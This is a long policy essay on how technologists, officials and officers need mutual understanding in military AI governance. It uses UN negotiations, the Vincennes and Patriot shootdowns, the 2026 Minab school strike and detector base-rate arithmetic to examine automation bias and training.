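# Training technologists, policymakers and officers to understand each other in military AI governance

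## Who has to understand whom when armed forces adopt AI?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that once needed a person's perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, choosing a supply route or summarising reports. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, also uses "AI" as a catch-all for techniques that let computers and robots solve problems "that previously yielded only to human cognition".

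Much of this software does not control weapons. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends something, such as a target or a route, which a person accepts or rejects. The Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran in early 2026, is an example. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Logistics software predicts when an engine will fail or how much fuel a brigade will use. General-purpose language models, the technology behind commercial chatbots, can draft orders, translate messages and summarise intelligence. Their makers built them for the general public, so an army that adopts one has to find out for itself how well it performs military tasks.

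Military AI governance means the laws, international commitments, policies, tests and procedures that determine which AI systems armed forces may build, buy and use, and how. Treaties are a small part of it. A clause in a purchase contract, a test report or a standing order about who may approve a strike can at times matter more. Governance can apply at many stages of a system's life. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024), UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, lists eleven, from "pre-design" through testing, procurement and use to decommissioning.

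The people involved in military AI governance fall roughly into three groups. Technologists are the AI specialists who research, build or test AI systems in companies, universities or government. Officials are the civilians who make, negotiate or oversee policy: ministry staff, diplomats, procurement staff, legislators and their aides. Officers command troops, plan operations and advise commanders, and this group includes most military lawyers. The groups overlap, since an officer may run a procurement programme and a test engineer may work for a ministry. But their training differs. Few computer scientists have studied the law of war, for example, and most diplomats have never had to read a table of error rates.

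### A targeting aid from design to use

A mid-sized army might want software to search drone video for rocket launchers. The software would draw a box around anything that resembles a launcher and give the box a score. An officer would then decide whether to pass it on as a target. This product is hypothetical, but the steps it goes through are ordinary.

At the company, engineers choose the training pictures and set the score above which a box appears on the screen. If they lower that score, the software finds more launchers but also marks more lorries and farm machinery. The engineers see the score as one number in a configuration file, but for the army it is a trade between danger to its own troops from missed launchers and danger to civilians from false boxes. The law of war limits how the army may make that trade, because attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones.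 The engineers therefore need an officer to explain the consequences of each kind of mistake in the field, and a lawyer to tell them which mistakes the army may not simply accept.

Procurement officials decide whether to buy. The company offers them an accuracy figure, say 94 per cent. An official who knows a little about AI will ask which pictures produced the figure, how many of them showed no launcher, and whether the ministry may run its own tests and repeat them after every update. An official who doesn't may sign a contract that leaves the ministry with no right to find out. The officials need an AI specialist with no stake in the sale and an officer who can describe the terrain where the army expects to fight.

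The next step is test and evaluation, which measures a system's performance and failures before and during use. Government testers do this work, but they can't guess which conditions matter. Suppose the company trained the aid on summer footage of open desert and the army means to use it over snowy forest. This difference between training data and conditions of use, called distribution shift, usually lowers accuracy, and testing on more desert footage would not reveal the drop. The general who signs the release has to be able to read the testers' report and notice what they did not test.

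A military lawyer then reviews the aid. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to the treaty to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. States differ over whether software that does not itself fire a weapon needs such a review. If the lawyer does carry one out, the conclusion depends on facts that other people know. The aid might be lawful when used as one source among several, but unlawful if a unit strikes on the basis of its boxes alone. The lawyer needs officers to explain how crews will use the aid in practice, and AI specialists to explain how it fails and whether retraining will change it after the review.

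Finally, an officer on a night shift sees a box with a score of 0.8 and has two minutes to decide what to do. She needs to know what the score means (it may not be an 80 per cent chance of anything), where the testers tried the aid and what usually fools it. This is AI literacy, which means understanding how AI systems work and fail well enough to use, buy or regulate them sensibly, but not to build them. Officers could learn it in professional military education, the schooling they receive at academies, staff colleges and war colleges during their careers, or on a course for the particular system.

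### Too much trust and too little

The officer on the night shift may rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject it even when it is more reliable than the alternative (algorithm aversion).

Suppose an experienced analyst working alone judges 75 of every 100 suspicious objects correctly in any terrain, while the aid gets 90 right over desert and 60 over forest. An analyst who overrules the aid everywhere after seeing it make one embarrassing mistake will get 15 fewer right per 100 over desert than the aid would have. A colleague who accepts all of the aid's judgements will get 15 fewer right per 100 over forest than by working alone. Calibrated trust, which US military documents call "justified confidence", is trust that matches how accurate a system is in the conditions at hand. Here, that means relying on the aid over desert and on one's own judgement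 over forest.

So a general lesson that machines err, or that they outperform people, would help in one terrain and do harm in the other. The officer needs both figures, 90 and 60. She can have them only if testers tried the system in both terrains and somebody passed on the results in a form she could use. The quality of her judgement therefore depends on AI specialists and procurement officials whom she will probably never meet.

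### The same system at the negotiating table

A diplomat from the same country now goes to Geneva, where the best-known talks are about lethal autonomous weapons. A group of governmental experts has held them since 2017 under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The aid leaves the attack to a person, so it falls outside the usual description of such a weapon. It fits instead in a separate track that the General Assembly opened in 2024, focused on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. Yet a software update that sent the aid's boxes to an armed drone with nobody in between could move it into the talks on autonomous weapons. The diplomat needs an AI specialist to tell her how small a change that would be.

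Much of the negotiation is about single words with technical content. In 2025, according to Bruun and colleagues, India, Japan and Singapore were among the states that wanted a system to count as an autonomous weapon only if it identifies, selects and engages targets. These states warned that leaving out "identify" could make the definition include weapons such as guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were among those that replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. To judge that dispute, a delegate has to know what a missile's guidance system does, which engineers and officers can explain.

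States also argued about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross held that the law of war already implicitly requires such control, while the United States called it useful guidance but not a legal requirement. India and Israel were among the states with reservations, including about whether the phrase would apply during design as well as use. That question matters in practice to the company's engineers, because a duty of control at the design stage would apply to their work.

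Some of this comes from states' interests rather than ignorance. Bruun and colleagues call the disagreements over definitions only "seemingly technical" and trace them to each state's interest in a broad or narrow remit. Better-taught delegates would still have to follow their instructions. An episode from September 2026 also suggests this, if the account is right. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN*, relays a report from anonymous sources that US and Russian diplomats reworked the text during the last 15 hours of talks in Geneva, deleting phrases that would have required AI weapon systems to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Testers would have had to turn those words into measurements, and the diplomats who deleted them may have fully understood that.

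Whatever diplomats agree on, somebody will raise verification, which means checking that another state is keeping the agreement. Satellites can count missile silos but can't read a number in a software configuration file. Diplomats may therefore have to settle for a confidence-building measure, which reduces mistrust between states through information or contact without limiting weapons. For example, states could exchange notes on how their armies test targeting software. To choose sensibly, diplomats have to know what an outsider could inspect in a piece of software and what their own army would refuse to show.

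### Training as an international commitment

States have started to include training in international texts. The plainest wording is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They accept that they should take appropriate steps to train the personnel who use military AI or approve its use. The training should teach them enough about a system's capabilities and limits to judge when to use it, and reduce the risk of automation bias.

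In the imagined case of the targeting aid, the provision covers the officer on the night shift and the commander who cleared the aid for her unit. It does not cover the diplomat or require the company's engineers to learn any law. Algorithm aversion doesn't appear in it either. The declaration is not legally binding, and it sets no training hours, syllabus, examination or duty to report. A government could therefore claim to have taken appropriate steps after a single afternoon slide presentation.

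Far more states support the General Assembly's resolutions, but the resolutions contain much less about training. In resolution 79/239, of 24 December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. It encouraged states to hold exchanges on responsible use, together with academia, civil society and the private sector. It also recognised the importance of capacity-building, which means training (such as courses for diplomats), advice and other help that lets a state take part in negotiations and carry out commitments. But it called for cooperation in sharing knowledge with developing countries only "on a voluntary basis", and it did not ask states to train the people who use or approve a system.

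The resolution gave its firmest instructions to the Secretary-General, who had to collect states' views on military AI in a report and invite views from the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. This let AI specialists put their views in writing before every government. The report, the first by a Secretary-General on the subject, came out in June 2025. It was meant to summarise opinions and catalogue proposals for norms, so it could not create duties.

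The next resolution, 80/58, mainly arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, to be followed by a "written factual summary". The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which quotes this decision, dates the resolution to 1 December 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 167 states voted for it and five abstained. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

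The United States had launched the declaration with the clearest promise of training and had supported the 2024 text, but it now opposed a three-day discussion. In explaining its change of vote, the US delegation spoke of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

It also stayed away from the discussion on 15–17 June 2026. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) describes governmental and academic experts briefing participants on how armed forces apply AI. Many participants worried that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and voluntary pledges. Russia's representative rejected any binding measure, and participants reached no consensus on measures,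 though most thought more consultations would be useful.

The Assembly's members then backed more consultations. On 30 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, adopted a third resolution from South Korea and the Netherlands with 171 votes in favour. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. A committee text becomes a resolution of the Assembly only when the plenary adopts it, usually in December.

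The separate talks on autonomous weapons made slightly more progress. On 21 November, 128 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the deal leaves open whether future measures would be legally binding.

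None of these texts obliges a government to teach anyone about AI. International law is stricter about teaching the law of war. In the Geneva Conventions of 1949, states agreed to include the study of the conventions in their military instruction, in peace and in war, so a state whose army never teaches them is in breach. A state whose army gives officers an AI targeting aid without training them to use it breaks at most a political promise, and only if it made one. A lawyer could argue that the duty to take feasible precautions before an attack already implies some training in the tools used, but states have not put that in writing.

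## Does a lack of mutual understanding cause harm?

Governments that promise to train the users of military AI assume that ignorance of it causes harm. An accident in which someone misjudged a machine shows this only if the person lacked knowledge that someone else had, and would have had the time and authority to act on it. An inquiry can often establish that an operator was wrong, but it is much harder to establish whether training would have prevented the mistake.

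### The argument and the evidence from procurement

In 2020, much of the debate in Washington was about hiring AI talent. Horowitz and Kahn (2020), in *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom*, argued that hiring would not be enough because military leaders and senior officials would still make the decisions. Without basic knowledge of AI, these people would not know what to ask and might overrate their own understanding. The government could then field software that caused more errors and accidents than necessary. Congress had just told the Pentagon to write an AI education strategy for service members, but Horowitz and Kahn objected that most policymakers are civilians.

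Horowitz and Kahn's essay was a forecast. Its example of a politician who didn't understand the technology was a New York City council member who supported a 2017 bill on the city's algorithms but admitted, "I don't know what it is. I don't know how it works." The essay did not describe a military accident that better-informed officials would have prevented.

*Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025) describes how ignorance might lead to a bad purchase. Technology executives give talks that depict future enemies with autonomous weapons, and present their own products as the answer. Officials who know little about AI are convinced and argue for buying at once. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who run the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, think the products can do much less in the field than the presentations suggest. Mission-planning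 software, for example, may use a mathematical method which assumes that a small change in conditions produces a small change in results. War often breaks that assumption, as when the only bridge on a route is destroyed. Sellers have little reason to mention the assumption, so a buyer who has never heard of it won't know to ask.

Lindelauf and Meerveld also criticise technologists. Many companies and academics, they write, lack "defense literacy", an understanding of how military operations work. Engineers can build drones that avoid collisions without asking how much explanation a commander needs before acting on the drones' reports. But Lindelauf and Meerveld don't give an example of a purchase that went wrong, and they lead the kind of in-house centre that they want governments to build up.

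The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has firmer evidence. Its auditors studied 13 AI purchases, four of them by the Department of Defense, and interviewed officials at five agencies for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Officials at all five said limited access to data scientists, software engineers and similar experts was an obstacle to buying AI. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, staff buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to write criteria for choosing between bidders.

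The military examples are less clear-cut. Under early contracts for Maven, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the part of the programme that analyses imagery, could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries. But agency officials told GAO that the Pentagon had funded the work without well-defined requirements to get the software as quickly as possible, so haste explains the problem at least as much as ignorance does. The agency later held a two-day meeting on data rights with its lawyers and contracting staff. Its officials still wanted more training afterwards, but on intellectual-property clauses, not on how AI works. The Army also recognised a bad offer and rejected it. The proposal was for AI targeting software at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million a year across the fleet.

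GAO recorded delays, weak contracts and high prices, not casualties. Its sample does not represent all federal purchases, and much of its evidence is officials' own accounts of their difficulties. It did not recommend training, but it told four agencies to collect and share lessons from their purchases, because none of them required staff to record what they had learned. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency, staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage confused different types of dwelling. They also expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images, a problem known as distribution shift, but they left no record of this for the next buyer.

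### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose computers track aircraft by radar and can direct missiles at them. The crew had to judge within minutes what a computer's output meant, a task similar to that of people using current AI, although Aegis did not learn from data. The airliner was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but sailors in the control room reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

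Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the case to argue that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. They say Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, largely supports this account, since the system's recordings showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. But "rejected" overstates how clear the output was. The radar could not tell an airliner from a fighter, so the crew had to work out the type of aircraft from the numbers Aegis supplied.

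One of the mistakes does look like it came from not knowing the equipment well enough. An operator reported a military transponder code as well as the civilian one. He had probably left his device set to the range of the airfield at Bandar Abbas, where the airliner had taken off, and picked up a military plane on the ground. Someone who understood the device well would have distrusted that reading. It is hard to know now whether the operator had never learned this or forgot it in the rush.

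Much of the rest had little to do with ignorance. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so sailors had to compare successive figures on a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Intelligence reports had warned of F-14s at Bandar Abbas. The captain had less than four minutes to decide, during a gun battle, and Fogarty's team thought stress might have led sailors to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

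David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. His ship had no Aegis system and was not in the gun battle, so a better understanding of Aegis can't explain why his judgement was more accurate.

Practice under pressure with the real displays might have saved Flight 655, and so might a screen that showed plainly whether an aircraft was climbing. A lecture on how the system worked probably would not have. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme on decision-making under stress, which covered both training methods and displays.

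### The Patriot deaths of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot crews made the opposite mistake. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computer classifies radar tracks and, in automatic mode, can launch without a further order from the crew. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen. The computer had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system falsely reported a ballistic missile.

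The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The crew had completed their training, but it had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for, but in this war Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

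With those two numbers, if the computer had mistaken just one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false alarms alongside nine real attacks, so almost half of its alarms would have pointed at friendly aircraft. The error rate is hypothetical, but the reasoning holds for any rare threat in a crowded sky. An AI specialist could teach it in an hour, and both the crews and the commanders who decided how much the system should do by itself needed to understand it.

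The Army had trained the Patriot crews to trust the machine, so more of the same training would have made the problem worse.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, two systems that can fire with very little human involvement. The study attributes the differences in how crews use them largely to the two organisations. The Army favoured automatic operation and trained its crews accordingly. The Navy kept people in closer control and put more effort into teaching them to understand and question the system.

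This comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. A ship's captain is a senior officer with a large team in the same room, whereas a lieutenant may be in charge at a Patriot console. The two systems also faced different air traffic in 2003. The deadliest error involving either system happened on an Aegis ship, but the Navy then had fifteen years to change its training before 2003.

The British board also found causes outside the crew's control. The software's definition of a radar-homing missile covered types from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have fired. The battery lacked the wider picture of the airspace because some of its communications equipment had not yet arrived. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. A narrower definition might have spared the Tornado whatever the crew believed about their computer, but to write one, the engineers would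 have needed somebody to tell them which missiles Iraq had.

### The school in Minab

The 2026 strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, reportedly involved a current AI system. It is the hardest case to judge because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

Investigators outside the US government agree on the main facts. According to a UN fact-finding mission, reported in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), two US cruise missiles hit the school on 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. The mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Amnesty International, which put the dead at 156, found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the Revolutionary Guard compound next door.

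The US government has not accepted responsibility. In late June President Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us", according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB. But the military's preliminary findings pointed to a US targeting mistake, according to The Journal, citing The New York Times. The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base, and planners had set the coordinates using outdated data.

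The AI system Maven helped to choose weapons as well as targets in the campaign, according to senior US officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Press accounts of the attack on the school rely on unnamed people with knowledge of the inquiry. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reporting, gives their view of what went wrong with the data. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the change of use in 2019, but they recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying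 flaws in the intelligence.

According to Bloomberg's sources, cited by EconoTimes, military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. The sources also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

If these reports are right, officers believed the software was performing a check that the company considered somebody else's job. One sentence in a user course could have corrected that belief, and an officer who had heard it would have known to ask for the date of the latest image. The Minab strike would then be the clearest example of harm from mutual ignorance, since Palantir could equally have learned what its users were assuming.

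But well-informed officers would still have had a wrong record and very little time. Bloomberg reported that work on target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes, and that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site, which it linked to staff cuts. Even before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven had matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than two thousand. With so few people for so many targets, an officer may know that records go out of date but have no chance to check them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, saying that human approval may not be enough when AI reduces the time people have to intervene.

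AI may also be getting too much of the blame. GZERO Media observed that people focus on AI when things go wrong even if there is no evidence that anyone used it, and named outdated intelligence as the likely cause at Minab. Later reports of a Maven recommendation are some evidence that AI was used, but they don't make outdated intelligence a less likely cause, because a wrong label in the database could just as easily have put the school on a list that people compiled by hand.

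Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). For now, over-reliance on AI is an explanation that unnamed insiders have given reporters, and some of them may prefer it to blaming staff cuts or a neglected database.

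### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Mutual ignorance might also damage relations between a government and its suppliers. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

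In August, a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, which rests on a different law.

Parts of this dispute involve facts that one side could teach the other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that current models are not reliable enough for weapons that fire without human involvement, and testers could measure that reliability for a given task. The majority on the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Engineers can explain to officials and judges that how far a supplier can alter a model after delivery depends on how the customer installs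 it. Technologists may not know that US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban autonomous weapons.

If both sides learned all this, and tests showed that Claude was reliable in some weapon, Anthropic might drop its condition on weapons. It would have no reason to drop its condition on mass surveillance, because opponents of mass surveillance would still object to it if the software worked well. The government had refused restrictions of every kind, so better information about a particular use would probably not have changed its answer either.

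Most of the dispute therefore looks like a conflict of aims. It is about whether only the government may limit a product's military use, through law and policy, or whether a private company may also do so through its contracts. People who understand each other perfectly can disagree about that. More knowledge could even increase the disagreement, if engineers who learned how targeting works then asked for further limits.

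Training cannot fix ignorance caused by secrecy. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the Minab strike. In June, Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). He could not have learned this from a course in military affairs, because only the Pentagon could have told him.

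### Does training shift the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the nearest human operator tends to take the blame when a highly automated system fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, operators took much of the blame although the automation had made it hard for them to see what was going on.

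A training programme can make this worse. Once a captain has taken a course on automation bias, the army can cite her attendance as evidence that she knew better, and investigators have less reason to ask why the display was confusing or why she had only two minutes. A course also costs less than new software, and a general will find it easier to order than a slower campaign.

Some research on automation bias raises this suspicion. Kahn and colleagues call the bias "primarily a human factors and training issue". They think failures blamed on the software are often human error, unless standing procedures tell operators to follow its recommendations without critical thought. Applied to Minab, that view could leave the officers at Central Command with nearly all the blame. Palantir has already said the data was not its responsibility, and under that view whoever cut the civilian-harm team would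 not be held accountable.

Defenders of training have a good reply, but it commits them to much more than courses for operators. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that just placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. She points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer handles the launch better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible without steering. This works because the aircraft's design, the flight manual and the pilot's training fit together. Kahn wants armed forces to design systems, organisations and doctrine that account for human bias, and she expects them to hold commanders as well as operators responsible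 for accidents.

Teaching people is also different from blaming them. An inquiry can conclude that a course would have helped an operator and still hold the commander responsible for not providing one. The people who control design, tempo and doctrine also have plenty to learn. If they know how quickly target records go out of date, a commander can insist on more time to check them, and an official can write a contract that requires the supplier to flag old ones.

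The objection still holds wherever training is the only thing that changes. A perfectly informed operator with the same screen, time and authority might well have noticed on the Vincennes that the airliner was climbing. At the Patriot console, with one minute and poor communications, she would have had less chance of catching the mistake. At Minab she would have needed time to ask for a newer image and the power to keep the site off the list until it came.

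### How far the cases support training

The accidents support teaching designers, suppliers and commands as well as operators. In all of them, a change to the equipment could have helped even a badly informed crew: an altitude trend on the main screens of the Vincennes, a narrower missile definition in Patriot, or a prominent date on each target record in Maven. Somebody had to know enough to ask for these changes. The designers of Aegis needed to learn how sailors read a display under fire. Palantir needed to know what its users took for granted, including anything Central Command expected that the company had not promised.

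The cases suggest that operators benefit more from practice on the actual system, including its typical false alarms, than from a general course on AI. The Patriot deaths also suggest that training does harm if it teaches operators to trust a system without figures to justify that trust.

The cases are weak evidence that ignorance is a major cause of harm. People study these accidents because they ended in disaster. Far fewer records exist of times when an officer who understood a system overruled it, or when an ignorant one was lucky. GAO's evidence has a similar gap, since the auditors did not compare purchases made with enough experts to purchases made without them. To find out how much training would help, researchers have to compare the decisions of people who have had it with the decisions of people who haven't. Kahn and colleagues' experiment with West Point cadets is one of the few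 attempts to do something like that with future officers.

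## What do officers and officials need to know about how AI systems work and fail?

The Patriot crews of 2003 had trained on generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. To judge an alarm, a person needs some arithmetic and a rough idea of where a model's answers come from, neither of which requires writing code.

### How a model learns from examples

To build a model that detects rocket launchers, engineers collect thousands of pictures in which people have marked every launcher. The model is a long formula that turns the pixels of a picture into a score between 0 and 1. It contains millions of adjustable numbers, which start out random, so the first scores are useless. A training program compares each score with the human label and changes the numbers slightly to bring the score closer to the label. After many rounds, launchers get high scores and lorries get low ones.

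The formula uses whatever separated the two groups in the pictures, because nobody writes a rule about what a launcher looks like. If most of the launchers stood on sand and most of the lorries on tarmac, sand may raise the score. Engineers can't easily discover this by reading millions of numbers, so they test the model on labelled pictures held back from training. But those pictures usually come from the same collection, so the launchers in them also tend to stand on sand. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and Bastian, 2025) points out that machine learning assumes the training and test examples come from the same distribution, which may not hold in the field.

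A score of 0.8 means that the picture fits the pattern of the marked launchers better than a picture scoring 0.6 does. It can be read as a probability only if a test has shown that about 80 per cent of the boxes with that score contained launchers, and that result holds only for the mix of vehicles in the test.

### Fifty launchers among 10,000 vehicles

Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers. An AI detector finds 95 per cent of the launchers (47 or 48) and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,950 vehicles (199). Although both error rates look small, only about 19 per cent of the roughly 247 alarms are correct.

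The company could honestly have reported a much better figure if half of its 1,000 test pictures had shown launchers. The same detector would then have raised 475 correct alarms and 10 false ones. Launchers are far rarer in the field, so false alarms outnumber correct ones there. If distribution shift also causes the detector to raise false alarms on 5 per cent of pictures without launchers, up from 2 per cent, only about 9 per cent of its alarms are right.

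| Situation | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company test: 500 launchers, 500 others | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| Field: 50 launchers, 9,950 others | about 48 | 199 | 19% |
| Same field after distribution shift | about 48 | about 498 | 9% |

A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The detector in the second row sorts 98 per cent of the vehicles correctly, but a broken detector that never raised an alarm would sort 99.5 per cent correctly.

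A commander should therefore ask how common launchers are in her area and what rate of false alarms the testers measured in that terrain and season. She should also ask how many launchers the detector misses. Missed launchers raise no alarm, so somebody has to search a sample of the unflagged footage by hand to estimate the number.

She also has to know how many alarms her staff can check. At two minutes each, 247 alarms take one person about eight hours, or one shift. The 545 alarms after the distribution shift take 18 hours. If she doesn't add people, her staff will start approving boxes without really looking.

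Finally, she should ask what else confirms an alarm. Suppose a second, independent source confirms 90 per cent of the real launchers and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the false alarms. About 81 per cent of the alarms it confirms are then correct. The source has to be independent because a second model analysing the same photograph will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

### What the software does well

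A detector whose alarms are right 19 per cent of the time is very useful for deciding where to look, even though an alarm alone is a poor reason to fire. Checking 10,000 vehicles at two minutes each would take 333 hours without the detector. With it, the job takes about eight hours and misses two or three launchers. Time savings like this help explain how twenty soldiers using Maven could match a targeting cell of two thousand.

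A detector gives the same picture the same score throughout a night shift, which a tired analyst may not. This consistency makes its errors easier to measure, but it also means that every unit with the same software makes the same mistake.

Models now handle some tasks nobody trained them for. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO gave a general-purpose image model blurry pictures of military vehicles cut from three videos of the war in Ukraine. Without extra training for the task, the model named the type of vehicle correctly 81 per cent of the time in one video and 88 per cent in another.

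Language models can help with staff work. In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer, lists uses at nearly every stage of military planning, from summarising orders to drafting annexes and playing the enemy. He asserts these strengths without measuring them. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, likewise writes in a Modern War Institute article that AI can process in seconds what would take trained soldiers hundreds of hours, but he gives no measurement.

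Some evidence suggests that models can stand in for other players in a crisis. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis simulations. The models' choices were close to the human ones in the first rounds but drifted away later.

Models can also learn when to hand a decision to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports that models made this choice near-optimally once they had more time to reason and the researchers had told them the penalties for errors and human reviews. The test covered only yes-or-no predictions with known penalties. An army rarely knows in advance how much harm a wrong strike would do, but it might use this method to sort routine reports.

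### When the field differs from the test

In the third Ukrainian video, the TNO model was right only 45 per cent of the time. Alblas and colleagues link the differences in accuracy between videos to video quality. The three videos supplied only 289 pictures in total, so the percentages are rough, but a gap of 43 points is hard to dismiss. A buyer who saw only the average would not have known that the model did so much worse on one video.

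Two of the same researchers also worked with other institutes and defence companies to test whether an army could skip collecting its own training images. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran eight families of ready-made detectors on new military footage from France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a car. The best one approached 30 per cent average precision, where 100 is perfect and both missed objects and false detections lower the score. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved results on the aerial footage but worsened them on the ground footage. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the camera angle from that of the snow.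 It concludes that training on military footage is still crucial.

Engineers can recover part of the accuracy that a vehicle detector loses on aerial images of a new region. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, attribute much of the loss to differences in lighting, camera angle, road layout and local vehicle types. They generated artificial images of the new region and improved detection by 4 to 23 per cent over training on the old region alone.

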